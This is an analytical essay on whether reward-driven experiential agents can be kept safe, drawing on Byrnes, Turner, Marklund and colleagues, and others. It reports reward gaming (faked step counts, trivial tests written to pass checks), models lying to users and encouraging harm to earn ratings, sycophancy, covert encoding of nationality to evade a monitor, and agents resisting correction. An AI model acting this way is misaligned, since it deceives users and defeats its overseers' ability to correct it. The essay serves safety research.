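# The safety of reward-driven agents in Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience"

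## What Silver and Sutton propose and what they say about safety

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is an essay about where the next large gains in artificial intelligence (AI) will come from. The best-known AI systems of recent years learned mostly from text that people had written. Silver and Sutton predict that systems that learn mainly from their own experience will overtake them. These systems act in the world, observe what happens and adjust their behaviour. Silver and Sutton expect them to become superhuman in many fields, and sketch a way to keep them directed at what people want. The essay is a preprint of a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book. It is eight pages long, with no equations and about a page on risks and safety.

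Silver and Sutton are both known for their work in reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. Sutton published one of the field's basic methods in 1988 and co-wrote its standard textbook. According to *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), by the Canadian institute Amii, he had recently received the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, when he presented the essay's ideas at a conference in Edmonton. Sutton also argues, separately from Silver, that humans should accept power passing to AI. Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led RL at Google DeepMind. His team there built AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself rather than by copying human games.

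### Agents, rewards and human ratings

An RL *agent* is a program that chooses actions. Its actions change its surroundings, called the *environment*, and a *reward function* turns what happens into a number, the *reward*. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead. In chess the reward arrives only when the game ends, so a program needs a value function to judge whether its position at move 20 is good. An agent that plans ahead generally uses this estimate to compare plans. The estimate can be wrong in situations unlike those in training. This matters to Byrnes (2025), who argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the essay's plan for controlling such agents would fail.

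A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing. Developers then usually ask raters to compare several of its answers, and train it further so that it is more likely to produce the kind the raters preferred. This is also reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from a person's opinion of the answer.

### Why the authors want to leave human data behind

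Silver and Sutton argue that when most of the field moved from RL to LLMs, it gained breadth but gave up agents' ability to discover things for themselves. In their account, RL programs of the 2010s mastered board games, video games and a few industrial tasks such as data-centre cooling. These were all closed problems with a single, exactly defined reward, and the programs never extended to open-ended problems whose rewards are harder to define. They also argue that high-quality human data in mathematics, coding and science is close to exhausted, and that imitation alone is unlikely to take a system beyond human ability in many important fields.

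Silver and Sutton's main recent evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result is impressive, but mathematics is an easy case for their thesis because a proof checker returns an exact verdict almost instantly, using very little compute, and few goals outside mathematics have anything like it. On a panel with Silver, the physicist Kyle Cranmer made much the same point, that RL works well where experiments are fast and nearly free, whereas each experiment on a real physical system takes time and money (Harris, 2025, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*).

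The essay gives four features that will set experiential agents apart.

Silver and Sutton expect agents to operate in long *streams* of experience. A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little over to the next conversation. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could follow sleep, activity and diet for many months and adjust its advice as trends appeared. Silver and Sutton point out that a single step in such a stream may bring no benefit or even do harm in the short term and still contribute to long-term success. An observer who sees only that step will therefore find it hard to tell a good long plan from a bad one.

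The agents will take *real actions*, such as running code, operating a computer through the same screen a person uses, steering a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. Silver and Sutton want them to explore and to find strategies "that might never occur to a human".

Their *rewards* will come from measured consequences.

The agents' *reasoning* need not resemble human thought. Present models reason in chains of human-like sentences, but Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for computation. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They argue that people got past each of these views by testing ideas against the world, and that an agent has to do the same. It could do this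 by learning a *world model*, which predicts the effects of its actions, and using it to plan.

### Tasting the cake

The third feature matters most for safety. Silver and Sutton call it "human prejudgement" when a person rates an action before anyone knows its consequences. They contrast this with *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment itself.

A reward is grounded, in Silver and Sutton's sense, if it comes after the action and measures an effect of it. In their cake example, a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who only reads and scores the proposed recipe has prejudged it. Similarly, a trainer who approves an exercise programme on paper has prejudged it, but grounded rewards could come from the user's report of how tired they were after following it or from a device that records their resting heart rate. A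 person can therefore be the source of a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes humans.

Silver and Sutton object that prejudgement limits an agent's performance, because the agent cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. The usual example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Go tradition had dismissed such a move, as Lightspeed recalls in *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), and a panel of experts scoring moves one by one would presumably have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

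That seems right about performance, but prejudgement also has a use that the essay doesn't discuss. Someone who examines a plan in advance can reject it before it does any damage, whereas a grounded reward arrives only after the agent has acted. This difference hardly matters for cakes, but it matters a good deal for a medical treatment or control of a power grid.

### The reward scheme, step by step

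Silver and Sutton list many things in the world that can be measured, including cost, error rates, health metrics, profit, exam results, likes, income, pleasure and pain, and energy consumption. One could build an agent to maximise any one of these, but they concede that such an agent does not look like a general-purpose assistant that people can steer. They therefore propose a reward that users can reshape.

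A user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness". The reward function, which could be a neural network, converts the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into one number. For fitness, that number might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results. The agent learns by trial and error to raise the number. The user also gives feedback, such as how satisfied they are, which is used to adjust the reward function. Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*, with user feedback as the goal at the top level and the measured signals as the goal at the lower level.

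A simplified formalisation, which is not in the essay, makes the structure easier to see. Let g₁, g₂, …, gₙ be the measured signals at time t, and let each have a weight w. The reward is

r(t) = w₁g₁(t) + w₂g₂(t) + … + wₙgₙ(t)

and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It sets the agent's time horizon. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, a reward 100 days away counts for almost nothing. At 0.99 it still counts for more than a third of its full value. Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months and years, which in these terms means a γ very close to 1. The outer loop then changes the weights so that the policy the agent learns from them earns better feedback from the user. (A neural network could combine the signals in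 far more complicated ways than a weighted sum, but the two loops would be the same.)

An example with invented numbers shows how the scheme is meant to work. Suppose the fitness reward gives 0.5 points for every thousand steps and 1 point for every hour of sleep, and subtracts 0.1 for each beat per minute of resting heart rate. A day with 10,000 steps, 7 hours of sleep and a heart rate of 60 scores 5 + 7 − 6 = 6. A day with 16,000 steps, 5 hours of sleep and the same heart rate scores 8 + 5 − 6 = 7, so the agent learns to have its user sleep less and walk more. When the exhausted user complains, the outer loop raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 2. The two days now score 13 and 12, so the agent goes back to recommending a full night's sleep.

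In this example, the user complained in time and knew what was wrong, and the agent had influenced the complaint only by giving bad advice. Still, the approach is attractive because the user did not have to write a perfect reward at the start. It also asks little of the user, who comments now and then while the wearable device supplies readings all day. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they write that a small amount of human data "may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". The drawback is that the agent optimises the current weights very hard between comments.

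In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer a second reading of the scheme, in which grounded human feedback is the single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective. The weighted signals then become an *intrinsic* reward, one that the system constructs for itself as a means to better feedback. In the notation above, the agent maximises the discounted sum of the user's feedback and uses the weights to do so. This reading is mathematically tidier, but it changes the agent's goal. A satisfied report from the user is evidence that the weights are right on the first reading, but on the second it is what the agent works to obtain, and an agent could obtain it by improving the user's fitness or by influencing the user. The essay does not choose between the readings. It also leaves open how quickly feedback should change the reward, and whose feedback counts when an action affects someone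 other than the user. Silver and Sutton present the scheme as one approach that "may meet" the requirement, and they allow that others may exist.

### The risks they concede and the benefits they claim

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experiential learning will increase certain safety risks, and they write that a safe transition surely requires further research. They warn that automation may displace workers. People may misuse any AI, but the risks are greater with an agent that acts by itself over long periods in pursuit of long-term goals. Such an agent also leaves humans fewer opportunities to step in, which Silver and Sutton say "requires a high bar of trust and responsibility". Systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. The last two risks follow directly from long autonomous streams and non-human reasoning, which the essay recommends,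 so a developer could not simply drop these features and keep the rest of the programme.

Against this they set three safety benefits.

An experiential agent keeps learning, so it can adapt when a pandemic or a hardware fault changes the conditions around it, whereas a fixed system may go on behaving as before. Silver and Sutton think it may be even more important that the agent could recognise when its behaviour causes human concern or distress, and modify that behaviour. But an RL agent changes its behaviour to get more reward, so even an agent that recognises distress will avoid causing it only if distress lowers its reward, now or later. The benefit therefore depends on the reward function being right, or at least getting corrected.

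The second benefit is that developers and users can often correct a bad reward function step by step, because feedback can modify it. Silver and Sutton apply this to the paperclip maximiser, Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them. In their version, signs of human concern lead to a change in the reward function before paperclip production has consumed the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone game the system or neglect long-term well-being. They add that, as with human goal-setting, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

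The comparison is fair up to a point, since most ordinary misjudged targets do get fixed this way. But trial and error works only if people notice and survive the errors, and if the agent lets them fix the target. Silver has publicly accepted the first condition. At the September 2025 panel in Heidelberg that Harris reported, the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, where one wrong setting could melt the beam pipe. Silver replied that RL belongs in "areas where mistakes are small", so that a system can learn from them to avoid large ones, and said he would not recommend letting an AI loose on nuclear arsenals. This is sensible advice about where to use RL, but it is hard to reconcile with an essay whose agents act autonomously in the open world, where nobody can be sure in advance which mistakes will be small.

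The third benefit Silver and Sutton suggest is that the time taken by physical experiments "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. A new drug, for example, needs trials in patients however clever its designer. This is plausible for drugs and materials, but the brake is much weaker in software and mathematics, where experiments are themselves computations, as with AlphaProof's hundred million proofs.

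### Two companies

Each author now has a company built on these ideas. Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round of funding, at a valuation of $5.1 billion, and that Silver has promised to give away everything he earns from his shares. The investors include Sovereign AI, a British government fund that also offers its companies time on the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). In September six more "cofounders" joined, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026).

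The company's plan allows less human data than the essay does. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, calls the Era of Experience the company's "north star" and describes a "superlearner" with no pre-training and no human data. AlphaProof, by contrast, started from a hundred thousand human proofs. The essay's safety scheme also needs some human data, because it uses user feedback to correct the reward. "No human data" may refer only to the data the system learns its abilities from, which would leave room for feedback on its goals, but the announcement does not explain where such feedback would enter.

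Two other investors do bring up safety. Lightspeed, in a passage headed "Building this, safely", praises Silver for thinking carefully about what it means to release such systems. Index Ventures writes in *The Superlearner* that it "pushed hard on governance" and found his answers convincing. Both firms have a financial interest in the company, and neither describes a technical method or governance rule that an outsider could check.

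Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they describe agents that never stop learning, unlike LLMs, whose internal settings stay fixed while people use them. They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that any agent is so much simpler than the world that it has to rely on rough approximations and keep revising them.

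The two companies appear to differ over simulation, which affects how much the essay's natural brake, the slowness of the physical world, would restrain their agents. Ineffable's agents are to learn by acting inside simulated worlds, according to The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports*. A simulated experiment can run as fast as the computer allows, so the physical world would slow such an agent only when it had to check its results there. Sutton thinks simulations written by people are far too small to stand in for reality. If he is right, the brake would last longer. Javed makes an exception for simulators that agents build from their own experience and correct as they go.

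## Theoretical arguments that the reward scheme would fail, and the replies

Steven Byrnes wrote the most detailed reply to the essay's safety scheme. He has worked for years on how to give safe goals to RL agents that plan ahead with a learned value function. Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents will overtake LLMs, but he expects their reward scheme to produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die and cooperates only while doing so serves its own goals. He gives several arguments for this, and some could hold even if others fail.

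### Gaming the measured signals

Byrnes starts with specification gaming, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not want. An agent rewarded for its user's step count could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's sleep could drug them. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner. Programmers have to write the reward function in code, and Byrnes doubts that anyone can code "support human well-being" without leaving such loopholes, so he invites readers to try and promises to find the loophole in what they write.

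Silver and Sutton's answer is that the user will complain and the reward will change. An invented example shows how far that can go. Suppose the fitness agent's daily reward is

w × (steps / 10,000) + (1 − w) × (hours of sleep / 8)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that user feedback adjusts. If the agent coaches its user honestly, the user walks 9,000 steps and sleeps 7.5 hours. If the agent shakes the tracker instead, the tracker records 30,000 steps and the user sleeps 7 hours.

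| Weight on steps (w) | Reward for coaching | Reward for shaking the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Cheating increases the total reward until w falls below about 0.03, where 2.1w equals 0.0625(1 − w). So feedback can stop the cheating only by giving the step count almost no weight. At w = 0.02, a thousand extra steps add about as much reward as one extra minute of sleep, so the agent has almost no reason to get its user walking. Nearly all the reward then depends on sleep, which the agent could increase with sedatives.

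A richer reward function could do better. Silver and Sutton allow it to be a neural network, which might count steps only when the user's heart rate rises with them. The paint shaker would then earn no reward, and the agent would have to fake both signals or find some other trick. Byrnes expects that it would find one. He thinks putting a learning algorithm inside the reward function may change how the agent games the reward but won't stop it from doing so.

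This leads to his main objection to bi-level optimisation. He pictures the outer loop as choosing from a family of possible reward functions, each with different weights on perhaps a hundred measured signals. He calls this family a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every function in it leads to dangerous behaviour, a cleverer way of choosing among them would not help.

The inference is valid, but it depends on every reward function in the family being dangerous, and Byrnes has shown only that some simple ones are easy to game. He also says that his reading of the scheme is a guess, because the essay describes it so briefly. Silver and Sutton have not shown that the family contains a safe reward function, or that user feedback would lead to it. The gap in their argument seems more serious, since they are the ones proposing to build the agents.

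### Paying for means as if they were ends

An agent can also go wrong without any trickery if its designers reward it for something that is only a means to what they want. For example, step counts are a means to fitness, and exam results are a means to speaking Spanish. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even slightly confusing means with ends can be disastrous.

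Their example has three states. In the common state the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it moves to an intermediate state and receives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always heads for the goal earns about 0.97 per step on average, because it reaches the goal only about once in a hundred steps. Suppose the designers mistakenly assign a reward of 5 to the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under this mistaken reward, always heading for the goal earns 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

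Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of confusion between a state's value in itself and the value of what it can lead to, this happens once M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely revisit the most valuable states but can easily repeat a state that is useful mainly as a step towards them. They give the example of a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment builds up from short periods of resisting a compulsion to long ones, and a cured patient leaves. If the reward function rewards each short success, the therapist gets the most reward by keeping patients on short periods indefinitely.

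User feedback can carry the same error. Marklund and colleagues show that when people judge short stretches of behaviour partly by what they expect to follow, a standard method of learning rewards from their choices treats the expectation as the reward. A language student may report satisfaction because fluency feels close, and a tutor that learns from such reports could score well by maintaining that feeling, even if the student never became fluent. Sutton and Andrew Barto warned of the general problem in their 1998 textbook, where they wrote that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without reaching the real goal.

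The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. Silver and Sutton could also reply that someone would notice the stalled therapist and fix its reward. Marklund and colleagues agree that a well-meaning provider would, but point out that the agent might then settle on another intermediate goal, which would need its own fix.

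### Plans judged by a learned estimate

Even a faultless reward function might not give an agent the goal its designers intended. The reward corrects a planning agent's value function only after the agent has acted. This is soon enough for most mistakes, but Byrnes worries about plans that nobody can reverse, such as the agent copying itself to outside computers or editing its own reward function. Silver and Sutton also want agents to come up with novel plans, the kind a value function is most likely to misjudge.

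Byrnes thinks the clearest cases of goal misgeneralisation are human. Many people refuse an addictive drug even though their brain's reward system would register it as good. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect, in a sense editing their own reward function. We approve because we see this from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written that reward function would see an agent overruling it.

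The argument shows that an agent's goals can differ from its reward, but not in which direction. Byrnes accepts that these differences might happen to cancel out errors in the reward function, but he thinks this unlikely, and nobody has offered a reason to expect it.

### Correcting an agent that plans ahead

RL researchers currently manage both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, and if they don't like what it does, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to be profitable, for quite a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and work around it. Such an agent might behave well under observation while it gathered resources or copied itself elsewhere.

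The time horizon determines how much an agent stands to gain by this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correction would cost the agent 0.5 per step, as measured by its present reward. Avoiding the correction is then worth

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

which is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 500 at γ = 0.999. If evading its overseers would cost the agent 50 in lost reward, it gains by evading them only when γ is above 0.99. The long horizons that Silver and Sutton want would put their agents on the wrong side of that line. A shorter horizon would help, and some of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind have studied a method called MONA that works this way. But Byrnes, like Silver and Sutton, thinks that the most capable agents will need long-term goals. He just regards this as bad news.

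The calculation assumes that the agent foresees the correction, can prevent it, and judges the time after it by its present reward. The first two assumptions depend on the agent's ability, and Byrnes does not say when or at what capability level they would hold. He also expects developers to train away any early warning signs, so good behaviour in the meantime would be only weak evidence against his view. He may be right, but this makes his prediction hard to test before agents have these abilities.

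The third assumption depends on the agent's design, which the essay leaves open. An agent might instead count whatever reward it later receives. It would then favour any change that made reward easier to earn. In the tracker example, it would favour w = 1, where shaking the tracker earns 3 a day, and it would have a reason to steer the user's feedback that way.

On the second reading of the scheme, user feedback is the agent's overall reward. This removes the incentive to protect the old weights, because the agent loses nothing when they change, and a complaint even helps it by showing which weights to use. But the agent now has a reason to control the feedback. If flattery, pressure or a doctored rating form would raise the user's ratings by 0.5 per step, controlling the ratings is worth the same 500 at γ = 0.999. Byrnes makes this objection too, arguing that an agent can raise its score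 by forcing or altering the person who gives it.

### What language models inherit

These arguments can sound far-fetched to people who use chatbots, since most chatbots seem genuinely friendly. Byrnes agrees that the friendliness is usually genuine, and attributes it to how LLMs learn. The first stage of training directly teaches an LLM to write what people write in a given context, so it picks up human habits, including decent ones. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that later training mostly selects among habits the model already has.

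An RL agent learns from people in a different way. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but this doesn't make it want to queue, let alone respect the queue. Everything it comes to want derives from its reward. Most humans have something in their reward system that makes kindness and fitting in feel good for their own sake. Byrnes thinks a safe experiential agent would need a counterpart, which nobody knows how to write. He suspects that the human version responds to what a person is thinking as well as what the person does, which no signal on Silver and Sutton's list could capture. He works on this problem, and in December 2025 he published a post calling for a field of "Reward Function Design".

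How far the contrast applies depends on how much human data the agent starts with. Byrnes has in mind a system whose behaviour comes almost entirely from RL. The essay allows some human data, so an experiential agent could begin as an LLM and keep some of the habits it learned from that data. Byrnes would then worry that more RL would gradually remove those habits, which he thinks is already happening to LLMs on a small scale. The "superlearner" that Sequoia describes uses no human data, so it would not have learned them.

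Two months before the essay appeared, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) gave a more general warning in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* against building superhuman agents before anyone knows how to control them. They propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own in the world, which could help with research, including research on how to build more powerful AI safely. One of their safeguards is a training objective that does not depend on real-world interactions, which is close to the opposite of a grounded reward. This would remove the incentives described above, provided that a very capable system can be kept free of goals. Bengio and colleagues offer ways to reduce the risk that goals emerge, but they do not show that goals won't emerge.

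### Would developers have to solve gaming anyway?

Some commenters on Byrnes's post thought the problem might be self-limiting. An AI that does research and games its reward will produce papers that look good and code that doesn't work. If so, nobody will get extremely capable agents out of RL without first learning to prevent gaming, and whatever prevents it could also help with safety.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about a reward button. The owner asks an agent to make a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money has arrived and the owner has had time to check that nothing is wrong. Fake results earn no reward, so the agent has to become competent. Nobody has to define good conduct, and the arrangement works until the agent can seize the button. Byrnes compared this arrangement to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then demanding obedience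 in return for more.

The reply works for tasks whose success an owner can eventually confirm, if agents can learn from such rare rewards. Byrnes expects that they can but cannot yet show it. The commenter objected that an agent capable of tasks at this level might already be able to seize the button, so leaving it alone for a year would be real evidence of safety. Byrnes agreed that it would be, if the agent *could* seize the button and chose not to. They also disagreed about whether AI could do the missing safety research. The commenter thinks that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Byrnes thinks that in alignment research an agent would learn to produce convincing arguments, and that people in the field are demonstrably bad at telling these from correct ones.

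### Turner's objection: reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner rejects the assumption, common in warnings about RL, that a trained agent wants reward. He argues that reward is better understood as a signal that strengthens whatever produced it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. When the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because doing so would make it care about buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor.

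If Turner is right, the definition of RL does not imply that a trained agent will try to seize its reward or its feedback channel. In a later post on his site, TurnTrout, he criticises Bengio for making that inference. But his objection is a weaker defence of Silver and Sutton's scheme than it may seem.

Turner's essay may not apply to the agents Silver and Sutton want, which would plan with a model of the world. Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay addresses methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without such a model. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputes Turner's conclusion for a broad range of RL algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because an LLM has already learned the concept of reward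 before RL begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce reward-seeking spontaneously.

The other difficulty is that Byrnes's case doesn't depend on the agent wanting reward. Turner distinguishes reward-seeking from specification gaming, and he accepts that gaming is common. Training could reinforce shaking the tracker just as it reinforces collecting rubbish. The robot that leaves the button alone does so to protect its present goals, which also gives it a reason to resist anyone who wants to change them. Quintin Pope makes nearly the same point in a remark that Turner includes in a footnote. He says the AI would probably want control of the button, if only to stop others from using it to change its values. The horizon calculation then applies as before, with the agent's learned goals in place of its reward.

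Turner's general optimism is similarly limited. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a reader asked about very long RL training on real outcomes, he replied that it "could be a very bad idea", though he did not think it would obviously lead to disaster.

### Conduct that experience makes harder to undo

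In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) offer some mathematical support for the hope that experience can teach an agent to behave well. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and its environment rewards one or the other. They compare agents that weigh the two by a fixed formula with agents that learn from how often each choice has been rewarded.

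The fixed formula does badly. The probability that the agent puts the task first is

σ(aT − bC)

where T and C measure how much is at stake for the task and for the rule, a and b are fixed weights, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. If a is above zero, a large enough T pushes the probability towards 1, whatever the rule. An assistant would almost surely send out a document that it should never share, once the request was urgent enough. Brennan and colleagues say that such an agent "can be bought". The fitness reward has the same weakness between one user comment and the next.

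A larger reward cannot induce the learning agent to break the rule, because the agent goes by how often a choice has been rewarded and ignores how much is at stake. It also keeps following the rule for some time after the rewards for doing so stop. Suppose it has met a situation 100 times among people who always rewarded following the rule, and then enters training that rewards only completing the task. It takes about 100 further encounters before it breaks the rule more often than not, or about 1,000 if it had met the situation 1,000 times among people.

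Occasional violations come much sooner, because the wait for the first one grows only with the square root of past experience. The first becomes more likely than not after 12 encounters in one case and 37 in the other, and sooner if many copies of the agent are running. The protection from past experience also depends on a long memory. An agent that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation switches to breaking the rule within seven encounters, however much good experience came before. An agent built to adapt quickly over a stream lasting years, as Silver and Sutton want, might well be closer to this agent than to one with a long memory.

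Tests with small neural networks support the view that memory matters. Networks that learned to predict which choice would be rewarded, and kept retraining on their whole history, broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 encounters per situation with task-only training. Similar networks that saw only the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters. Networks trained by RL, which are closer to what Silver and Sutton propose, always kept the rule at the stakes they had met in training. But when Brennan and colleagues doubled the highest task stakes, even the RL networks with full memory broke it 69% of the time.

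Brennan and colleagues find that only a built-in prohibition guarantees that an agent will obey a rule it must never break, though a mistaken prohibition can also do harm. This is an argument for some human prejudgement. Their model also assumes that the agent cannot influence which choice its environment rewards, and they acknowledge that it leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators. It therefore supports Silver and Sutton when feedback is not manipulated, but does not answer Byrnes's argument about captured feedback.

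## What experiments and deployed systems show about outcome rewards and user feedback

The experiments relevant to these arguments used language models and small RL systems. None of their agents pursued a goal in the open world for months, as Silver and Sutton's would, and several research teams chose conditions in which they expected failures. The results can therefore show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often an experiential agent would fail.

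### Training on users' ratings

If user feedback is the agent's overall reward, Byrnes expects the agent to learn to control the feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this with LLMs in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other LLMs.

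In one setting, simulated users asked for help booking a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give the model bad ratings when it admitted the error. After training, the model told them the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

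Most people would not reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues also tried a version in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than before the training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

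Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using a second LLM to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. But in the booking task, the model then stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Silver and Sutton could object that most of these ratings were not grounded. A user who rates the assistant before going to the airport has not yet experienced the consequences of its reply, and a rating collected after the trip would penalize the lie. But it might not penalize the assistant for talking the user out of the trip, because that user never finds out that the booking failed. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the model after they had decided. The simulation gave those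 who went ahead a good experience at first, and the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows that measuring consequences helps only if they are measured late enough to catch the harm.

The study used no real users and trained with a horizon of only one or two steps. Training with horizons of up to ten steps was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The study therefore supports Byrnes's claim about captured feedback but doesn't test his claim about long horizons.

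### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, as the lower level of Silver and Sutton's scheme also does. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

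OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday night its staff were changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. This is good evidence for Silver and Sutton's claim that people can notice a bad reward and correct it.

However, users' ratings had not revealed the problem before the release. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it followed the users' judgement. An outer loop that adjusted the weights to earn better ratings would presumably have made the same choice. User feedback was among the signals that staff watched after the release, and it may have helped them see the mistake, but they had to interpret it. They also had a written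 description of how the model should behave, which explicitly discourages flattery.

The correction was easy because OpenAI still had the old version, GPT-4o did not resist the rollback, and anyone who chatted with the model could see the fault. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so many people could notice the problem. If an agent gave one person subtly bad advice for years, only that person would be in a position to notice, and they might be happy with the advice.

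*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer horizon might help, but it also gives an agent more to gain from tricks that take several steps.

### Shortening the horizon

MONA removes the agent's reason to learn such tricks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action. To stop it from being short-sighted in what it does, an overseer adds a reward for actions that look useful for the future. In state s the agent chooses the action a with the highest

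r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. MONA in effect sets the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick now that pays off later. The overseer decides on A without seeing what the action leads to, which makes it a case of what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. In one, an LLM wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The LLM trained with ordinary RL learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of better tests. The LLM trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

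In another setting, an LLM rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The LLM trained with ordinary RL learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this LLM's performance fell sharply, while that of the LLM trained with MONA hardly changed.

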